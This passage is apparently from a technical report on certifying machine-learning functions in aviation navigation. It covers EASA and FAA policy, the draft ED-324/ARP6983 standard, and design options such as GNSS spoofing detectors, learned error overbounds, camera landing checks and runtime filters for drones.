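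A receiver manufacturer needs rules for its own part of aviation as well as general standards. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the framework to the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA's list of such drafts, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, did not include it at the end of May, and Ryan still described it as a future step on 10 September. Some of the delay comes from the breadth of the task. Under EASA's terms of reference, the regulations that may have to change range from aircrew licensing and air traffic control to drones and aerodromes.

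EASA (2026) announced that the draft Issue 03 widens the technical scope to include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which reasons from written knowledge. The draft also adds Level 3, the highest of EASA's AI levels, which describe the role left to people and are separate from design assurance levels. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 as assisting a person, Level 2 as acting under human oversight and Level 3 as operating with little or no human intervention. A detector that only warned the crew would probably be at Level 1. One that made the receiver discard GPS by itself might be at Level 2, and a designer could well prefer that because there are six seconds to act on an approach.

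Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications one at a time through special conditions and certification review items, which set out what a particular project must show. It bases them on the objectives in the concept papers.

### What the first standard will leave out

A joint EUROCAE and SAE committee, formed in 2019, has been preparing a standard numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If the European and American authorities both recognised it, a company could follow one process for both regions, as it does now with DO-178C.

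Work on the standard has gone slowly. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from SAE International and EUROCAE for an FAA meeting, reports about 1,800 comments from the first American ballot and a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow by mid-2027.

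SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue to supervised models that developers train offline and then leave fixed, up to design assurance level C. These limits would exclude some interesting designs for detecting spoofing. An autoencoder that learns only from clean signals is usually considered unsupervised, and so is the first stage of Bensch and colleagues' detector. A meta-learning detector that adjusted its weights in flight would also be excluded, because it would not be fixed. Its developers could instead adapt it on the ground and release it as a new version after repeating the tests affected by the change.

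The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors. For most learned functions, security means preventing tampering with the model or its data. But a spoofing detector routinely works against an attacker who helps create the radio signals it receives. A manufacturer could satisfy the whole standard without showing what happens when someone searches for a signal that the detector misses, though other aviation security requirements would still apply. EASA's 2024 concept paper has a section on information security for machine learning, and the committee has planned a separate report on the subject, with the same target date of 31 December.

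### Why level B matters for approaches

The limit to level C has the largest practical effect. SAE International and EUROCAE prohibit use of the standard if the safety assessment calls for a higher level. EASA's policy matches this. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency as initially accepting only applications whose learned parts contain no level A or B items, and report no agreement yet on guidance for those levels.

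Combining this with the FAA's typical grades for navigation failures gives:

| Use of the satellite position | Usual level | Within the planned first issue? |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vertical guidance | D | Yes |
| En route, terminal, and approach with lateral guidance only (LNAV) | C | Yes |
| Approach with less precise vertical guidance (LNAV/VNAV) | C | Yes |
| SBAS approach with vertical guidance (LPV) | B | No |
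| GBAS approach (GLS) | B | No |

Neither the draft standard nor EASA's initial policy offers a way to approve a learned spoofing detector, however accurate, if the safety case for an LPV approach relies on it. For cruise and less precise approaches, the draft standard would provide a process, but the applicant would still have to find enough evidence for the claimed rates.

One argument against the limit is that crews already fly LPV approaches with receivers whose resistance to spoofing nobody has quantified. A learned detector that caught most attacks might make those approaches safer, even if its developers couldn't meet the standard for level B. EASA's latest draft seems to allow for this argument. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft proposes lowering the required level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, except for the most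 catastrophic failures. For an LPV detector, that might lower the requirement from level B to level C. But this is a blog's account of a draft, and the applicant would have to convince a special EASA board.

The counterargument is that people may behave differently once they have a detector. An operator that would previously have told its crews to switch GPS off near a known spoofer might instead continue LPV approaches because the receiver shows no warning. Attacks that the detector misses would then be more dangerous than they were without it. The one-step reduction would be safe only if the estimate of overall benefit included such changes in behaviour.

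A designer might also try to lower the level by dividing the protection among independent functions, which the FAA sometimes allows. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower the level just because the learned component is part of a larger system.

The FAA has not published the same fixed limit, so a company could propose a level B detector to the agency as an individual project. But the FAA plans to begin with non-critical functions, so such a project would probably not come early.

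### What authorities have accepted

The best-documented acceptance is for Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. Collins replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computing with a compact neural network. The function is at level D because it only gives advice, which the pilot can choose not to follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company chose it as a trial for that reason.

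Collins began with a white paper that described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA and the company then wrote an issue paper, the FAA's usual document for settling questions about a novel design, which recorded how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations. The agreement applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network on the grounds that it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

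This shows that a neural network can get through the existing American process, and it sets a precedent for the form of the evidence. It is a much weaker precedent for a spoofing detector, partly because the software level is low. At level D, DO-178C does not require tracing code to a detailed design or measuring structural coverage, which are two of the hardest steps for a neural network.

Collins presumably also had an advantage in testing. Because the network stands in for an existing algorithm, engineers can use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any combination of inputs. Three million such comparisons without an unacceptable error would support an error rate of one in a million for similar inputs, and a computer can run them without flight tests. Spoofing detectors lack this advantage because no algorithm gives the right answer for every possible spoofing signal.

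In Europe, several manufacturers and suppliers have applied for approval of learned functions, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In September 2026, EASA listed its recent AI work for the Asia-Pacific authorities. The list contained guidance, research and the draft rules, but no approved product. A product may have been approved without publicity, since certification projects are often confidential. The aircraft examples in EASA's 2024 concept paper include a camera system for landing guidance, automatic taxiing and a tool that suggests radio frequencies to pilots, but no detector of satellite interference.

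## Designs that reduce what the learned part must prove

A designer who cannot prove how often a learned detector misses attacks can still choose how much depends on it. The same classifier could interrupt an approach, remove a satellite from the position calculation, or sort recordings after landing, and its mistakes would have different consequences in each role.

| Placement | Effect of a miss | Effect of a false alert |
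|---|---|---|
| Extra warning, with no credit in the safety case | Integrity stays as it was without the detector, if crews behave as before | The crew may abandon a sound approach (continuity) |
| Excluding or down-weighting satellites | A false pseudorange stays in the position (integrity) | The protection level grows (availability, or continuity during an approach) |
| Learned error model for the protection level | An underestimate makes the bound too small (integrity) | An overestimate makes the bound too large (availability) |
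| Monitoring on the ground or after flight | Nobody learns of the attack, but onboard protection stays the same | Analysts waste time, or controllers withdraw a good service (availability) |

### A warning outside the safety case

If developers claim no safety credit for the detector, they must show that the aircraft is acceptably safe without it, but they don't have to prove a miss rate. The main remaining hazard is a false alert that makes the crew give up good guidance. The FAA typically classifies that loss of guidance as major, which points to level C, so the planned standard could probably cover such a warning even on an LPV approach.

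The warning can still interrupt approaches when nothing is wrong. If it gives one false alert every 100 hours, it will interrupt about one in 2,400 such approaches, assuming each lasts two and a half minutes. That is five times the rate of interruptions that Annex 10 allows from all causes together.

A crew has more reason to believe the warning where attacks are common. Suppose the detector catches 99% of attacks. If one approach in 10,000 is under attack, there will be about four false alerts for every real one. If one in 18 is under attack, which is the share of Boeing flights with recorded position errors, there will be about 140 real alerts for every false one. An airline could therefore switch the warning on only near known interference, but crews would then get no warning of a new spoofer elsewhere.

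### Pairing a learned detector with a conventional one

An aircraft could carry both kinds of detector and warn the crew when either responds. If each misses 1% of attacks, and the misses are independent, both miss the same attack only 1 time in 10,000. But some attacks may be hard for both. If p is each detector's miss rate and a share β of the misses has a common cause, then

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

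For p = 1%, this gives:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 attack in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |

With half the misses in common, adding the second detector only halves the miss rate.

Gradual attacks are a plausible common cause of failure. Zelinka and colleagues' network made most of its errors on attacks that moved the position gradually, and these are also the weak point of Honeywell's inertial monitor. Suppose 10% of attacks are gradual, and each detector misses a tenth of those and none of the others, so that each misses 1% overall. Even if the two fail independently on gradual attacks, both miss 1 attack in 1,000, ten times as many as if their misses were independent across all attacks. If the attacker uses only gradual attacks, both miss 1 in 100. A check on the signals' direction of arrival might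 complement the network better, because signals from a single transmitter all arrive from the same direction, however slowly the false position moves.

The argument for independence also determines how much testing the pair needs. Under the 3/n rule, 300 attacks without a miss support a 1% miss rate for each detector, but showing directly that the pair misses at most 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 attacks. Developers can rely on the smaller test only if they have a good physical reason to believe that the detectors fail independently.

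False alerts roughly add up, so two detectors that each give one false alert in 100,000 tests give about two between them. To stay within the original allowance, each needs a higher threshold. In the simple test from the first section, with a fault of five standard deviations, the threshold rises from 4.42 to 4.56 and each detector's miss rate from 28% to 33%. The pair then misses 11% of these faults if the misses are independent, or 19% if half of them have a common cause, which is still better than the 28% for one detector alone. Warning only when both detectors respond would make false alerts much rarer, but the pair would then miss any attack that either one missed.

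### Excluding or down-weighting satellites

A detector that tests each satellite separately could remove suspect ones and let the approach continue. If a false alert removes the northern satellite from the earlier five-satellite example, the typical horizontal error grows by 41%. The loss of redundancy is worse, because RAIM cannot check the remaining four satellites and so no longer protects against real faults on them. The horizontal protection level, previously 58 metres, can no longer be computed.

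Even with the eight satellites in the WAAS example, losing one low satellite raised the vertical protection level from 33.3 to 48.6 metres, enough to end an LPV-200 approach. If losing any of the eight had that effect, a false exclusion rate of one in a million per satellite every 15 seconds would use up the whole continuity allowance.

Reducing a satellite's weight does less damage than excluding it. *A Machine Learning Framework for Weighted Least Squares GNSS Positioning* (2026) converts a model's quality scores into weights, partly because excluding degraded signals can worsen the satellite geometry. In the five-satellite example, doubling the assumed standard deviation of the northern satellite increases the typical horizontal error by only 20% and leaves RAIM with all five satellites. But if that satellite's pseudorange is 100 metres too long, the position still moves 33 metres, compared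 with 58 at full weight.

Either method depends on recognising bad signals, and the largest errors may be the hardest to recognise. *Robust Statistics vs. Machine Learning vs. Bayesian Inference* (2025) compared several learned models on recordings from Hong Kong. The models classified direct signals accurately but did worse on signals with no direct path to the receiver. Their predictions of pseudorange error followed the general trend, but none of the models reliably predicted large negative errors.

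Spoofing is another danger. If an attacker forges six of ten signals and the detector removes the four genuine ones, the remaining six all agree on a false position.

### Learned error models

A learned model could also estimate how large each pseudorange error might be, which the receiver would use to compute its protection level. In *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to output the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian overbound. For multipath, the network's inputs are the satellite's elevation and bearing, and the signal strength. Training penalises bounds that fail to cover the errors and bounds that are wider than necessary.

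On recordings from a car in city streets, the average error interval for one multipath error narrowed from 315 metres with the two-step method to 54 metres. For ionospheric errors during storms over Hong Kong, the intervals were about 70% narrower than those from a conventional SBAS method. Improvements of this size could make precise approaches available much more often.

However, Liu and colleagues calculated these intervals for a risk of 1 in 1,000. Their guarantee covers a finite set of probability levels. By default there are 100, evenly spaced, so the outermost are near 1% and 99%. The guarantee extends to a continuous range under three further assumptions about the distributions. Neither version establishes that the bound holds at a risk of 1 in 10 million.

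The guarantee also applies only to errors like those in the training data. In the car recordings, the average multipath interval ran from 7.8 to 62.0 metres, which excludes zero. That may be right for streets where reflections lengthen most pseudoranges. If the network gave the same interval on an open road, a measurement with no multipath error would fall outside it.

Roessl and García Crespillo (2025), in *Parallel Deep Quantile Estimation with Gaussian Overbounding for GNSS Multipath Modeling*, used learned multipath bounds in a version of horizontal ARAIM for trains. Their data were about 27 hours of recordings from a maintenance train around Málaga. The horizontal protection level exceeded the position error at every moment tested, and with good satellite geometry it was a useful 8 to 20 metres.

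This result doesn't extend to very rare errors. In Roessl and García Crespillo's simulations, with a million training samples, the network no longer gave safe estimates of the error that occurs one time in a million. That is understandable, since a million samples contain on average only one error that extreme on each side. They leave tests on other data sets to future work.

A system can also pass every test with a poor error model. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) combines satellite and inertial measurements, and every protection level held in its experiments. Yet in one of the two experiments, 79.2% of horizontal errors were more than three estimated standard deviations from zero, compared with the 0.27% that a correct normal model would give. The paper rightly notes that its perfect record falls orders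 of magnitude short of validating a risk of one in ten million.

None of these studies shows that a learned overbound still holds in new conditions. *CondUQ* (Wang, Wang and Zhan, 2026), which sorts GPS measurements into quality groups and fits a separate normal curve to each, explicitly leaves out-of-distribution cases for later work. If the true standard deviation in a new place is 50% larger than the learned one, an error beyond 5.33 learned standard deviations becomes nearly 4,000 times as likely. A fixed bound several times wider than the learned one would still hold. Some of the width that a learned model removes may therefore be the margin that protected users in conditions nobody had recorded.

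One remedy is to let the learned model only widen the bound:

σ = max(σ_conventional, σ_learned)

An underestimate then does no harm compared with the conventional model, and an overestimate only reduces availability. But this also rules out the narrower bounds that were the main reason for using a learned model.

Errors that ground stations can measure allow a better design. A check like WAAS's safety processor could test the output of a learned model of the ionosphere. The integrity case would then rest on the check, and the learned model would mainly affect availability. The check would also have to cover places between the stations, as WAAS's does now. This design wouldn't work for multipath at the aircraft, because no receiver on board has a surveyed position against which to measure the error.

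### A RAIM-style check on a landing camera

A network's output can sometimes be checked against the physical world. A runway's corners are at known positions, so the corners a network finds in a camera image should match how the runway would look from some possible viewpoint. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) used this constraint in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* to adapt RAIM to a landing system that needs no satellites.

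Their network estimates the image coordinates of the four corners and a standard deviation for each coordinate. A conventional program then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, and calculates where the corners should appear given that position and orientation. It tests the differences between the estimated and calculated coordinates, called residuals, against a chi-square distribution, as RAIM does. Eight coordinates minus six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, leave two degrees of freedom.

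Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. The version they chose for the integrity tests had an average error of 0.8 pixels. To test the check, they deliberately misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres, and the resulting residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check catches one kind of gross mistake, but the test doesn't provide a rate for the mistakes a network would make by itself, and the researchers say that real-world images need further study.

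The check also needs accurate standard deviations from the network. The network's estimates were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. With two degrees of freedom, the probability that noise exceeds a threshold T is e^(−T/2), so T = 23 gives one false alert in 100,000 images. If the true errors are 20% larger than the network's estimates, the rate rises to one in 3,000. Engineers can correct this for the validation images, but fog or an unfamiliar airport may need a different correction.

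Like RAIM, the check cannot detect errors that are consistent with one another. If the network detected a parallel runway of the same size instead of the intended one, all four corners would fit a position displaced to one side, and the residuals would stay small.

In a follow-up, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) added the missing protection levels. The calculation needs a fault rate, but a network's corner estimates have no fault record like the satellites', so the researchers assumed that faults were independent and had a probability of 1 in 10,000 per corner.

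With those assumptions, the chance of two faulty corners in the same image is about 6 in 100 million, negligible against the study's integrity budget of 1 in 100,000. This result depends heavily on the faults being independent. If only 1% of single faults came with a second fault from the same cause, such as glare, the chance of a double fault would be 4 in a million, or 40% of the budget. Four corners are too few to monitor for double faults.

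The experiments used simulated corner measurements with one pixel of random noise rather than a network's output. At 1 kilometre from the runway, the protection level along the flight path was over 400 metres with four points and under 26 metres with 30. At 2 kilometres, the sideways and vertical levels with four corners were between 24 and 52 metres, but fell to about 2.5 and 6 metres when another source supplied the aircraft's orientation. More measurements greatly reduce the protection levels, but these bounds will mean little in service until somebody measures how often the network's corners are wrong and how often several are wrong at once.

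### Runtime filters for small drones

Another option is to leave the learned function unchanged and filter its inputs or outputs. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares input and output filtering for small drones. The learned part is a controller, trained only on accurate positions, that keeps drones apart by telling each to slow down, hold its speed or speed up.

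Both filters first calculate the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the possible navigation errors. The action filter then overrides any command that fails a hand-written safety condition. The observation filter gives the controller that situation as input and accepts whatever it commands.

Zongo and Wei tested them in the BlueSky air traffic simulator, with about 65 drones per episode and 100 episodes per setting. They simulated errors of up to 60 metres along each axis and 2 metres per second in speed, in the directions that best concealed a conflict. They counted a near-collision whenever two drones passed within 100 metres of each other.

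| Navigation | Near-collisions per episode, no filter | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Worst errors | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all error levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The action filter made no measurable difference. Zongo and Wei think its condition, which covers only the next second, disrupted manoeuvres the controller had learned to carry out over several steps. However, only the action filter has a mathematical safety condition that an engineer could present to a certification authority. The observation filter depends on the controller responding sensibly to traffic that isn't there.

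The first row of the table shows the harm from treating good navigation as bad. Its size is uncertain because it rests on about 2 events against 8. Taken at face value, the filter adds 0.06 near-collisions per episode when navigation is accurate and prevents roughly 0.22 when it is degraded. Leaving the filter on all the time would then reduce total near-collisions only if more than about a fifth of episodes had degraded navigation. Switching it on only when needed would avoid the added near-collisions, but that requires a reliable detector of degraded navigation, and building one is the original problem.

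The study was done entirely in simulation. The filter needs a sensible limit on the navigation error. When Zongo and Wei set the limit at a tenth of the maximum, the filter gave little protection against larger errors. They also assumed that each drone's heading was correct, and they acknowledge that an attacker who could falsify headings might defeat the filter.

### On the ground and after the flight

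Once an aircraft has landed, the six-second limit no longer matters and a person can check each alarm. The Swiss helicopter classifier detected 38% of cases, which would be poor for a cockpit warning, but an analyst could find those cases by checking about 500 alarms, or 6% of all the flights. About three-quarters of the alarms matched the labels, and each false alert would take a little of the analyst's time.

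A live ground service has more influence on flights because a false alert would affect everyone who uses it. At an airport with 30 satellite approaches an hour, a ten-minute withdrawal would disrupt about five. Ground monitoring can also support availability without learned models, as in the Brazilian GBAS simulations. *Overbounding of Near Real-Time Estimated Ionospheric Gradient Slope in Low-Latitude Regions* proposes overbounding the ionospheric gradients that monitoring stations estimate and using the result in place of the worst-case model.

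Sorting recordings after flight could also ease the shortage of attack data, since every confirmed alarm adds a real example for training and testing. But a collection built only from alarms would leave out the attacks that the detector misses. To find those, analysts would also have to examine a random sample of the flights that it passed as normal.
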